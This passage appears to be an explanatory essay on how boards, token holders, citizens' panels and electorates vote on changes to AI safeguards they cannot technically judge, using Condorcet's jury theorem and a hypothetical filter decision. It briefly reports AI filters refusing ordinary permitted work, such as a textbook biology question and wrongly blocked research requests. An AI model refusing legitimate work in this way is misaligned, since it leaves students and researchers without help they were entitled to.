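# Voting on changes to AI safeguards when the voters cannot judge the technical risk

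## What a safeguard change is and who votes on it

A safeguard is a rule, filter, training signal, test or policy meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Companies change their safeguards when a model becomes more capable, when users complain that harmless requests fail, or when somebody finds a way around the existing protection. These changes sometimes go to a vote. The voters may be a company board, a legislature, the holders of voting tokens in a blockchain project, a panel of citizens or a whole electorate. Most of them cannot check for themselves what a change will do, so they rely on somebody else's account of it. Whether they decide well depends on that account, how much of it they understand, the voting rule, and what happens between the vote and the release.

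A safeguard change is any proposal to alter a safeguard. It loosens the safeguard if it permits more, and tightens it if it permits less. Neither direction is better in itself, since a filter can be too strict or too lax. A harmful change is one the voters would reject if they fully understood its effects, and a sound change is one they would accept. Because these definitions depend on the voters' own informed judgement, two boards that care about different things could fully understand the same proposal and rightly reach opposite decisions.

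Some further terms have fixed meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Non-expert voter | Someone with a vote who cannot check the technical claims about the change |
| Explainer | The person whose account of the change the voters rely on |
| Voter reliability | The probability that one voter picks the option they would pick if fully informed |
| Supermajority | A required share of votes larger than one half |
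| Expert review | Examination of the change by technically qualified people before it takes effect |
| Staged deployment | Release to a small share of users or uses first, with wider release only if the change passes set tests |
| Rollback | Return to the version in force before the change |
| Timelock | A fixed delay between approval of a change and its taking effect |

### Four kinds of safeguard

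Trained behaviour is the kind of safeguard that sits inside the model. For example, developers might reward a model, over many practice conversations, for declining to explain how to make a nerve agent. The resulting tendency is spread across billions of numerical parameters, so nobody can open a file and read the rule. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that the choice of training objective can build in trade-offs between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost, and that a few people usually make such choices.

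A filter is a safeguard that runs outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the safety classifiers that guard one of the company's most capable models. These classifiers are smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. A blocked biology request may go to a weaker model, Opus 5, under an arrangement that Anthropic calls "intentionally broad".

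Companies run release tests before a model reaches the public. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For any model that could, the company's rules at the time required a written case describing the main risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold. In September 2026, California made a version of pre-release assessment compulsory by requiring operators of AI chatbots to assess the risks before releasing a product, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

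Company policy sets when the other protections apply and how strong they must be. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties required protections to what a model can do, and its change log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the changes involve very little text. Version 2.2 amended a footnote about which attackers the company's security standard need not withstand. The footnote had excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, and the amendment widened this to insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, but it loosens the standard, and a director asked to approve it would need to know how many employees fall into the wider group.

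### Why specialists struggle to foresee the effects

A modern filter learns from examples, so its designers can state what they want it to do without knowing exactly what it will block. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* describes one such filter, which is meant to stop extended, end-to-end work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons while leaving general science and teaching material alone. When Anthropic later updated a classifier for another model, users reported a surge of wrongly blocked requests, including structural biology tasks and educational material on cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. These complaints show that some harmless work was blocked, but not what share of all requests was affected.

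A safeguard can also be inconsistent in what it blocks. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus refused to say what a k-mer is (a textbook term for a short stretch of genetic sequence) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. This is one user's experience, but no written description of the filter would have led a voter to expect it.

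Measurements can help voters judge a safeguard change, but only partly. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology filter on Fable 5. The company had accepted from the start that the filter would block many legitimate users, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while virology and toxicology stayed off limits. That figure is useful to a biologist who kept running into refusals, but a voter worried about weapons needs to know how many of the newly permitted requests come from people who mean harm, which a count of blocks doesn't show.

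Release tests can understate what a model can do. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, though it judged the resulting risk to be low. Even with full access to the models it had built, the company wrote by February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research ability had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

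The protections also depend on one another. Anthropic's 2024 plan for its stronger safeguards had four layers: controls on who gets access, real-time filters, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a rapid response to newly found ways of tricking the model. The effect of loosening one layer depends on how much the others catch and on what attackers try once they notice the change.

### Who votes, and what they can see

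A company board mostly sees what management brings to it, usually a briefing, a summary of test results and a recommendation. Directors can ask for more, but they rarely run tests themselves. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the scaling policy, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust also oversees the company. In April 2026, Anthropic added clauses to the policy that let the trust request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and that require management to brief the trust regularly. Without rights like these, an overseer depends on the people it oversees to be candid. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that OpenAI's chief executive gave the company's board inaccurate information about safety processes.

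A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out automatically under set conditions. Many projects issue governance tokens, digital units that anyone can buy and sell, and let token holders vote on changes to these programs. Each token typically carries one vote. An organisation that runs this way is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO.

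Giving each token one vote favours whoever has the most tokens. *Be Careful What You Vote For* (2023), an essay on the failures of such votes, points to venture capital firms and to exchanges that hold tokens for their customers. Voters can also borrow tokens. In October 2020 a project called BProtocol borrowed about $7 million worth of the tokens that govern MakerDAO, a lending system, used them to vote for its own proposal, and returned them. Because the code is public, token holders can in principle see more than any other group of voters, but most of them read a written description instead of the code they are approving.

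Citizens' panels bring together members of the public, often chosen by lot, to hear evidence and discuss it before giving a view. Bachmann and colleagues mention "alignment assemblies", which the Collective Intelligence Project has tested. They also suggest that a council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each affected group should get. They favour discussion partly because many people affected by an AI system are unlikely to know much about machine learning. Panel members see what the organisers and invited experts show them, so whoever picks the experts has considerable influence. AI companies have also sought public input on how models should behave, in less structured ways.

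Legislators have staff, hearings and lobbyists to inform them, but they usually vote on a duty and leave the engineering to the company. California's chatbot law of September 2026, described in Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and obliges operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The company still has to decide how sensitive the detector is. OpenAI supported the law, which regulates its product, and regulated companies are often among those who explain the technology to legislators. A separate law from the same week may help with this, since it directs the state to set rules for independent evaluators and keep a register of auditors with no financial ties to the firms they audit.

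An electorate has the least information to judge by. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, report from their polling that Californians like making laws by ballot but find many measures too complicated and often lack the information to choose. Voters look instead at who supports and who opposes a measure, and when in doubt they vote no. They had passed 35% of the 401 citizens' initiatives that had reached the state's ballot. Voting no leaves safeguards as they are, which is reassuring if the proposal would loosen one but much less so if it would tighten one.

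### Binding and advisory votes

A vote is binding if its result settles whether the change takes effect. It is advisory if somebody else still decides, with the result as one consideration. The label on the ballot doesn't reliably show which kind of vote it is. *Be Careful What You Vote For* recounts how holders of the Aragon project's token voted in 2022 to put its treasury, worth about $174 million, under their own control. The association that held the money kept it, and announced in May 2023 that it would not make the transfer. At Arbitrum, another blockchain project, token holders were voting 75% to 25% against a package that included about $1 billion in tokens for an administrative budget when they discovered that some of the tokens had already gone out. In both cases, what happened depended on who could move the funds. At an AI company, it similarly depends on the engineers and managers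 who can switch a filter off.

Binding public votes on a specific AI safeguard are rare, though California came close to holding one. In December 2025, Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules* counted five pending initiatives that would have been the first AI regulations put directly to voters. Two of them, one from OpenAI and one from the head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, were rival plans for protecting children from chatbots. The two organisations then jointly backed a single measure. It would have restricted what chatbots could show minors and required independent safety audits, according to Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)*. Other campaigners objected that it would shield technology companies from accountability, as LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child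 safety advocates* reported. None of the 14 measures that the California Secretary of State (2026) certified for the November ballot concerned AI, and the legislature passed its own chatbot law instead.

Americans did vote on data centres that November. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures, and voters took the restrictive side in 40. Nine of the 41 were non-binding statements of support or opposition; the rest included bans, temporary halts and zoning decisions. All of them dealt with land, power, money and local consent, and none addressed how AI models behave.

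Much of the evidence on how such votes go therefore comes from comparable decisions. In token votes, non-experts also approve technical changes that then take effect, but the voters have money at stake and can buy more votes. Ordinary citizens decide ballot measures, which have real consequences but usually cover broader questions than how to set one filter. Klaus and colleagues think that very few, if any, past technologies of this importance went through direct democracy. Nuclear power is a partial exception. Austrians voted against starting up a finished reactor in 1978, and Swedes voted on the future of their reactors in an advisory referendum in 1980.

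### A board of nine, and what its members may not know

A hypothetical company offers a chat model to the public. A filter blocks questions whose answers could help someone make a dangerous chemical, but it also blocks students who want help with ordinary coursework. The company's nine board members must hold a binding vote on whether to relax the filter. One engineer tells them that the change is safe, but none of them can check the technical claims.

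Each member has a 0.6 probability of voting correctly, which means voting against a harmful change or for a sound one. This probability is their voter reliability, and it is only a little better than the 0.5 they would get by tossing a coin. On average, 5.4 of the nine members will vote correctly, and a majority requires five. The 0.6 figure does not show whether members tend to make the same mistakes. All nine have listened to the same engineer, so an error in the engineer's account could mislead most of them at once.

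The members may not know what the change does, such as whether it makes the filter slightly less sensitive overall or removes whole topics from the restricted list. A clear explanation can fix this, and so can a sample of questions that the old filter blocks and the new one allows.

It is harder to learn how likely harm is. A member could study every question in that sample and still not know how many people with bad intentions will ask them, or how much the answers would help. The engineer may not know either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic cut off several users whose activity looked like weapons research, without knowing whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. Biology that leads to a vaccine can look much like biology that leads to a weapon. If a company cannot tell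 what its users intended even after reviewing their activity, a better briefing will not give a board reliable odds of harm in advance.

The hardest case is when voters do not realise that they cannot judge a proposal. In 2023 the token holders of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency payments, approved a proposal described as penalising cheats. Its author had added an extra function and later used it to obtain 1.2 million votes. There were only about 700,000 legitimate votes, so the attacker gained full control of the project. A voter who felt unsure could have abstained or asked a programmer to check the code, but the description gave most voters little reason to feel unsure. Even reading the code might not have protected them because, as the security researcher samczsun warned afterwards, a contract that can delete itself may not keep the code that voters inspected.

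The same thing can happen even if everyone on the invented board is honest. Suppose the engineer tested the relaxed filter only on questions in English, and it fails badly in other languages. Neither the members nor the engineer thought about other languages, and all ten would sincerely say they understood the change.

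## Deciding whether to vote, and on which part of the change

If a safeguard change doesn't go to a vote, the engineers who built the safeguard and their managers usually decide it. So opponents of a vote have to explain why that small group should decide, and supporters have to explain what voters can add when they cannot check the technical claims.

### The case for a vote

A patient decides whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon knows more about it, because the patient bears the risk. By the same reasoning, people who could be poisoned with a chatbot's help should have a say in how strict its chemical filter is. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when it affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost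 of a democratic process. A chemical filter fits this description well, since a victim may never have used the chatbot. But a vote gives weaker consent than a patient does, because it also binds the people who voted against. And on the invented board, the nine directors would be voting on a risk that falls mostly on people who are not on the board.

Experts also have their own interests. An engineer whose team has to answer user complaints has a reason to see the old filter as too strict. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, suggests that public participation may reduce the influence of those who profit most from AI. A vote can do this only if the voters' interests differ from the experts'. Directors who own shares, for example, gain from a more popular product, like the engineer.

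Users notice harms that engineers miss. A chemistry student knows that the filter refused a question from her textbook the night before an exam, while the engineer sees only one more blocked request in the logs. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a sample of Americans wrote rules for a chatbot in 2023, they asked it to accommodate people with disabilities. The developer's own rules discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility.

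Finally, people may accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair part in making it, an idea Huang and colleagues take from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. This matters to a company whose filter will anger some people however strict it is. But acceptance isn't evidence that the decision was right. Tornado Cash's token holders approved a proposal that gave an attacker control of the project.

### The case for leaving it to experts

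Whether the relaxed filter catches questions about nerve agents in Portuguese is a matter of fact that a vote can't change. Ter-Minassian takes this argument from the physicist Étienne Klein, who holds that scientific claims are established by evidence rather than public agreement. Experts can also decide faster than voters, which matters because engineers may need to close a newly found way round a filter within hours.

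Ter-Minassian cites the Covid-19 lockdowns as a case where expertise rightly overrode public opinion, but the example only partly supports the argument. Epidemiologists could forecast how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but how much schooling to give up in return was a different sort of question, which politicians mostly answered.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan bases his case against rule by the uninformed on a comparison with juries. He argues that jurors wrong a defendant if they convict without following the evidence, because they use power over somebody's life without the competence it calls for. He thinks any high-stakes decision that some people impose on others also requires competence, and that most voters in large elections lack it. One vote almost never changes the result, so they have little reason to study the issues or correct their own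 biases. Brennan therefore wants countries to consider epistocracy, which gives more political power to people who know more. One version he discusses is a council of qualified people that could block laws but not pass them.

How far this applies to a safeguard vote depends on who is voting. On the invented board, a single vote matters a good deal. If the other eight directors each have a 0.6 probability of voting correctly and err independently, they will split four to four about 23% of the time, leaving the ninth to decide. A director therefore has more reason to study the proposal than a voter in a national referendum has. But a director who studies hard and still can't follow the evidence is in much the same position as Brennan's jurors.

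In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund denies that knowing better gives anybody the right to rule. He argues that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. People can reasonably doubt any method of picking out the wise, since an educated elite may share biases that nobody has thought to look for. Estlund also thinks a procedure needs more than fairness, because a coin toss is fair. In his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a coin toss would. With a voter reliability of 0.6, the directors do only slightly better than a coin, and a misleading briefing could make them do worse. Estlund's argument is about states, which command people who cannot easily leave. Engineers don't command anyone, but the people endangered by a bad filter can't leave either.

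Hélène Landemore gives a more practical reply in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that large, varied groups can make better decisions than small groups of the ablest people, because experts with similar training tend to get stuck at the same point in a problem. She draws on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random mix of problem-solvers can outperform a team of the individually best ones. The model assumes that once one member finds a better answer, the others can recognise it as better. Non-expert voters can't do this with claims about a filter's error rate, but they often can with claims about how a refusal harms a student, so Landemore's argument is much more convincing for that part of the decision.

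### Aims for voters, means for experts

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims, including how to trade them off when they conflict, while officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Everyone can then have an equal say in those aims without mastering economics or engineering. Citizens also need ways to check on the experts, who might quietly pursue other aims.

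Ovadya and colleagues similarly accept that non-experts shouldn't make technical decisions, just as they shouldn't diagnose illnesses, but point out that many decisions about AI depend heavily on values. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise says that intelligence alone doesn't settle which ethical trade-offs an AI model should make.

Voters on the filter change can judge how many refused student questions are as bad as one dangerous answer, but they can't estimate how often either will occur. Suppose the engineer estimates that the relaxed filter would let the model answer 20,000 more harmless student questions a month and 2 more dangerous ones. That is 10,000 harmless questions answered for each dangerous one. A director who thinks one dangerous answer is as bad as 5,000 refused questions should vote for the change, and a director who puts the figure at 50,000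 should vote against it. They disagree about how much each harm matters, not about the facts, and a vote is a reasonable way to settle that.

But the engineer's estimate will be uncertain. If the change could cause anywhere from 0.5 to 8 extra dangerous answers a month, it would help between 2,500 and 40,000 students for each extra dangerous answer. A board that settles on a figure of 1,000 should approve the change anywhere in that range, and one that settles on 100,000 should reject it. Only a board whose figure lies between 2,500 and 40,000 needs a better estimate. It therefore makes sense to ask voters for their figure first. They can then see whether the experts' uncertainty matters, and will find it harder to change their figure later to get the result they want.

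This arithmetic gives every dangerous answer the same weight, although completing a recipe for a nerve agent is far worse than repeating a warning from a textbook. A director might refuse to let the recipe out, however many students would be inconvenienced by the safeguard that blocks it. Anthropic made a judgement of this kind on everybody's behalf when it chose to block many legitimate biologists because misuse could be catastrophic.

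### Value choices inside technical settings

Many choices that seem to be only about means also involve aims. For example, many filters score each question and block those that score above a cut-off. Suppose the score is an accurate probability, *p*, that answering would be dangerous, and the voters consider one dangerous answer as bad as refusing *r* students with harmless questions. Blocking a question then does more good than harm when *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the cut-off should be 1/(*r* + 1). An engineer who picks a cut-off of 1%, perhaps because it is a round number, has in effect decided that a dangerous answer is as bad as 99 such refusals. If the voters set *r* at 5,000, the cut-off should be about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the engineer's.

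Tests involve similar choices. If the relaxed filter catches all of 300 dangerous test questions, it could still be missing as many as 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. Whether 300 questions are enough depends on how bad it would be to overlook a failure. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that how sure a scientist should be before accepting a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a claim that a drug isn't toxic needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Somebody also has to decide which languages to test, and whether an answer available in any library counts as dangerous.

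Two technical solutions with the same error rate can also have very different side effects. The company could offset a looser filter by reading more of its users' conversations, or by making students prove who they are. An engineer might have no preference between the two, but users who care about privacy will. Bachmann and colleagues make a similar point about the choice of a model's architecture, or basic design. They consider the details too specialised for most of the public to decide directly. But the choice affects how well people can explain the system's behaviour and how much it harms the environment, and the public may have views on both.

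Christiano's division can work in these cases only if experts refer the value choices they come across back to voters. They won't reliably do this on their own, because an engineer may not notice that setting a cut-off involves a value choice. Ovadya and colleagues list the safety thresholds a model must meet before release among the decisions that could plausibly go to a democratic process.

### What companies have asked the public

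AI companies have consulted the public about aims several times since 2023. In the three exercises below, the participants had no binding vote.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a survey that the organisation ran with OpenAI. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans, who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the other 44, including all five of the top-ranked ones. The top statement was that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work, and should not rely too much on something they don't understand. As a group, statements about oversight ranked highest, and worries about overbearing regulation ranked lowest.

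The organisers wanted to find out which risks to build tests for, but the participants cared more about good governance than about any particular risk. The organisers also removed statements they thought nobody could act on, so participants could not vote on one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. Bachmann and colleagues, however, treat whether to build a system as the first decision that should be open to collective input. OpenAI had promised to consider the results and respond. It agreed that overreliance needed better evaluation, pointed to work it was already doing, and promised research in line with the recommendations, but named no specific change to a model or policy.

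Anthropic went further the same year by training a model on the public's answers. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who had at least some familiarity with generative AI and told them that their rules would be used to train a chatbot. Participants voted on about 34 statements each and could add their own. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and ideas that their training method couldn't carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

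To choose among the statements, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups of people with similar opinions. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree with it by the same probability for the other group. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cut-off of 0.723. This rule protects a minority from being outvoted. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's list of principles, or constitution, would contain as many separate ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95.

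Roughly half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The researchers trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well on language and maths. Human raters saw no clear difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness they slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, equivalent to it winning about 53% of comparisons. Letting the public write the principles therefore did no obvious damage. But the experiment can't show whether the same people would set a filter well, because people can agree that an AI should be as helpful as possible and that it should do no harm without saying how to trade one off against the other. The model with the public's constitution was for research, although Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later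 used one clause in training a model that it released.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about specific answers instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 sensitive requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

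Researchers at OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes and sent them to internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow more political content tailored to individuals, citing the risk of targeting people on a large scale, and it postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. The concern about scale has some merit, because a person ranking four answers to one request can't see what happens when a million people send it. But OpenAI decided by itself how much of that risk was acceptable, and it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

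In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment, while a broad group of its staff approved the final changes to the Model Spec. That October, the company reorganised the document around five values. It described its role as writing the Spec, setting boundaries and training models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

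### Who has the final say

In all three exercises, the company could take the answers it liked, reject the rest and still say it had consulted the public. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework describes how much power an organisation has actually given up. The last column applies the framework to the invented filter.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone | Managers set the filter |
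| L1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel gives its view, and managers interpret it |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the organisation uses a predetermined veto | The panel says how many refused students equal one dangerous answer, and managers can reject its figure only on grounds they published beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Managers must use the panel's figure if this is legal and technically possible |
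| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions, and is binding | A panel meets whenever the company wants to loosen the filter |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | The panels decide which future changes need a vote |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1. They note that the same survey could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the results and on what grounds it could reject them. OpenAI's 2025 project is also L1 by these definitions. Companies can choose a higher level. Ovadya and colleagues rate the Meta Oversight Board's regular binding decisions about individual posts as L4, but its advice on wider policy is only L1, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

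A public promise is not a binding commitment. In 2019 France brought together 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The president promised to put their proposals, unaltered, to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly by regulation. The citizens made 149 proposals. The government's 2021 climate law drew on them but weakened several of the main ones, as Ter-Minassian recounts.

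The company's veto has some merit, however. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level can be risky if participants are badly informed or somebody can manipulate the process, because the organisation may bind itself to a poor decision. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each kind of behaviour in isolation, for example by considering erotica without considering children's safety. Such answers are a weak basis for a binding rule. For safeguards, L2 looks like a reasonable compromise, because experts can stop a dangerous result, but only on grounds they chose before they knew the result.

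### What to ask of a citizens' assembly

One proposal would give citizens' assemblies, which are panels of citizens who deliberate for several days or longer, only two tasks. An assembly would say beforehand how much risk society should accept and for what purpose, and would later judge whether the company had kept to this. It would not diagnose technical failures, because that requires specialised knowledge, quick answers and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. It would not run an emergency response either, but it could set limits on one in advance. For example, an assembly might let the invented company's engineers tighten the filter immediately for up to 30 days when they discover a new attack, but not loosen it without a vote. A year later it would check how they had used that power.

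This arrangement gives ordinary people the questions they are best placed to answer. But if the assembly sets only broad values, the engineers who choose the cut-offs and design the tests also make the value choices those involve. A later review also can't undo a poisoning, though it can correct a filter that refused too many students. The assembly should therefore state its values in numbers engineers can use, such as how many refused students it considers as bad as one dangerous answer. The assembly or its representative should also see the resulting cut-off before the change takes effect.

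### Sorting the parts of a proposal

Whoever runs the vote should split the proposal into parts before writing the ballot, and ask four questions about each part:

1. Would people who agreed on all the facts still disagree about it? If not, refer it to experts.
2. Would better evidence change the answer? If so, ask experts to turn it into options with estimated effects, and let voters choose among them. If not, put it to the vote as it stands.
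3. Does it affect people who can't avoid it, and seriously enough to justify the cost of a vote? If not, staff can decide it and publish their reasons, even if it involves values.
4. Might somebody have to act before a vote is possible? If so, hold the vote in advance, on what they may do.

The decision tool that accompanies the Democracy Levels framework uses some similar criteria. It counts wide public interest and a need for varied perspectives as reasons to hand over more power, and emergencies and complicated interdependencies as reasons to hand over less. Layered safeguards have many such interdependencies.

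For the invented filter, the four questions give roughly this result:

| Part of the proposal | Who decides |
|---|---|
| How many refused students are worth one dangerous answer | Voters |
| How many more dangerous answers the new filter would allow | Experts |
| Which kinds of harm the filter should prevent | Voters, after experts explain what it can detect |
| The cut-off score | Experts, using the voters' figure |
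| How many questions to test, and in which languages | Experts, once voters say how much risk of missing a failure they accept |
| Which type of classifier to use | Experts, unless the options differ in something users care about, such as privacy |
| Tightening the filter in an emergency | Engineers, within limits that voters set beforehand |

The sorting doesn't settle whether the right people are voting. Nine directors can reasonably decide what risks their company is willing to answer for. They have a weaker claim to speak for students and possible victims, so they could ask a citizens' panel for the figure in the first row and publicly explain why if they choose a different one.

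The directors might then vote on three options instead of the engineer's original request to relax the filter. They could keep the present filter, relax it slightly, which would free about 8,000 student questions a month and add between 0.2 and 2 dangerous answers, or relax it fully, which would free 20,000 and add between 0.5 and 8. Each director could compare these options with the agreed figure, but would still rely on the engineer for the estimates.

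## Measuring what voters understand and what the gaps do to the result

Nine directors who each make mistakes can be right more often as a board than any of them would be alone, because the others can outvote a director who is wrong, but they can also be right less often. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when to expect each outcome.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two options by simple majority. One option is correct, each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, and they err independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right is then

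*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Condorcet's theorem is that if *p* is above one half, *P* rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, *P* falls towards 0.

The invented board has nine directors (*n* = 9), each with a 60% chance of voting correctly (*p* = 0.6). The chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine directors vote correctly are 25.1%, 25.1%, 16.1%, 6.0% and 1.0%, so the majority is right about 73% of the time. If *p* were 0.4, the majority would be right only about 27% of the time.

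| Voter reliability | One voter | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Adding two directors to the board of nine shows why size helps. They change the result only if the first nine split five to four and both newcomers side with the four. At a reliability of 0.6, they turn a wrong result into a right one 6% of the time and a right result into a wrong one 4% of the time, so the board of eleven is right about 75% of the time. At 0.4, the two percentages swap, and the newcomers make the board less likely to be right.

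Real boards rarely meet all the conditions. One option has to be correct, and for a safeguard change that is possible only once the directors have agreed how many refused students are as bad as one dangerous answer. Otherwise a five-to-four split may reflect different values rather than mistakes. The voters' errors must also be independent, and a secret ballot doesn't ensure this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence. All nine directors heard the same engineer, so 73% is optimistic.

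### How reliability falls below one half

Someone who has thought about a question can still be right less often than a coin toss if the evidence they see points the wrong way. The benefit of a looser filter is easy to see, since students complain when the chatbot refuses them and stop when it answers. The risk is that someone will someday get help with a poison, and nothing a director sees shows that risk. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology blocks likewise did not show how much the risk had grown.

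Suppose each director approves 80% of sound proposals to loosen the filter and 80% of harmful ones, because the directors notice only the benefit. Their reliability is then 0.8 on sound changes and 0.2 on harmful ones. If two thirds of the proposals are sound, their average reliability is 0.6, as before. But even if the directors otherwise err independently, the board is now right only 66% of the time, and it approves 98% of the harmful changes.

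A larger board wouldn't solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which reliability varies with the evidence. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence favours the correct answer, plus half the probability that it favours neither. In this example, that limit is two thirds. A board can therefore have a good average record and still almost never stop a harmful change.

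Directors can also make the opposite error. If the briefing mentions nerve agents on every page, they may reject a sound change because they can picture an attack more easily than several thousand students whose homework questions go unanswered.

### Why voters stay uninformed, and when they should abstain

Brennan's observation that voters have little reason to study the issues goes back at least to *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), in which the economist Anthony Downs argued that it can be sensible for voters not to inform themselves. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. A single vote decides the result only if the other votes tie. In an electorate of a million, the chance of that is at most about 1 in 1,250, and practically zero unless the vote is very close.

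A director has more influence but faces the same problem. If one director studies hard enough to raise her reliability from 0.6 to 0.8, the nine-member board's chance of being right goes from 73% to 78%. If all nine do it, the chance rises to 98%. Each director has to do all of her own studying for a gain of a few percentage points, so each may leave it to the others.

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows that voters who know less than others can prefer to abstain, even when voting takes no effort or expense and they lean towards one side. In the simplest case, there are two voters and only one knows the right answer. The uninformed voter can only do harm by voting, because a vote that agrees with the informed one changes nothing and a vote that disagrees turns a correct decision into a tie.

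The effect can be large on a small board. Suppose one of the nine directors is a chemist who has tested the filter herself and has a reliability of 0.95. The board is right about 81% of the time if all nine vote and 95% of the time if the other eight abstain.

People seem to behave roughly like this in experiments. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey gave some members of small groups better information than others, then had the groups vote. The uninformed participants mostly adjusted for their ignorance, though not completely and not all to the same degree. Turnout, winning margins and the quality of the decisions were close to the theory's predictions. The theory also implies that uninformed voters should sometimes vote rather than abstain, to offset colleagues who would back one side whatever the evidence.

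But the participants in these experiments knew whether they had received the information. A director often doesn't know whether a confident colleague has tested the filter or only read the same briefing. If eight directors defer to a ninth who is no better informed, the board's chance of being right drops from 73% to 60%. So before anybody abstains, the directors should ask each other what they have checked.

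### Voting no when in doubt

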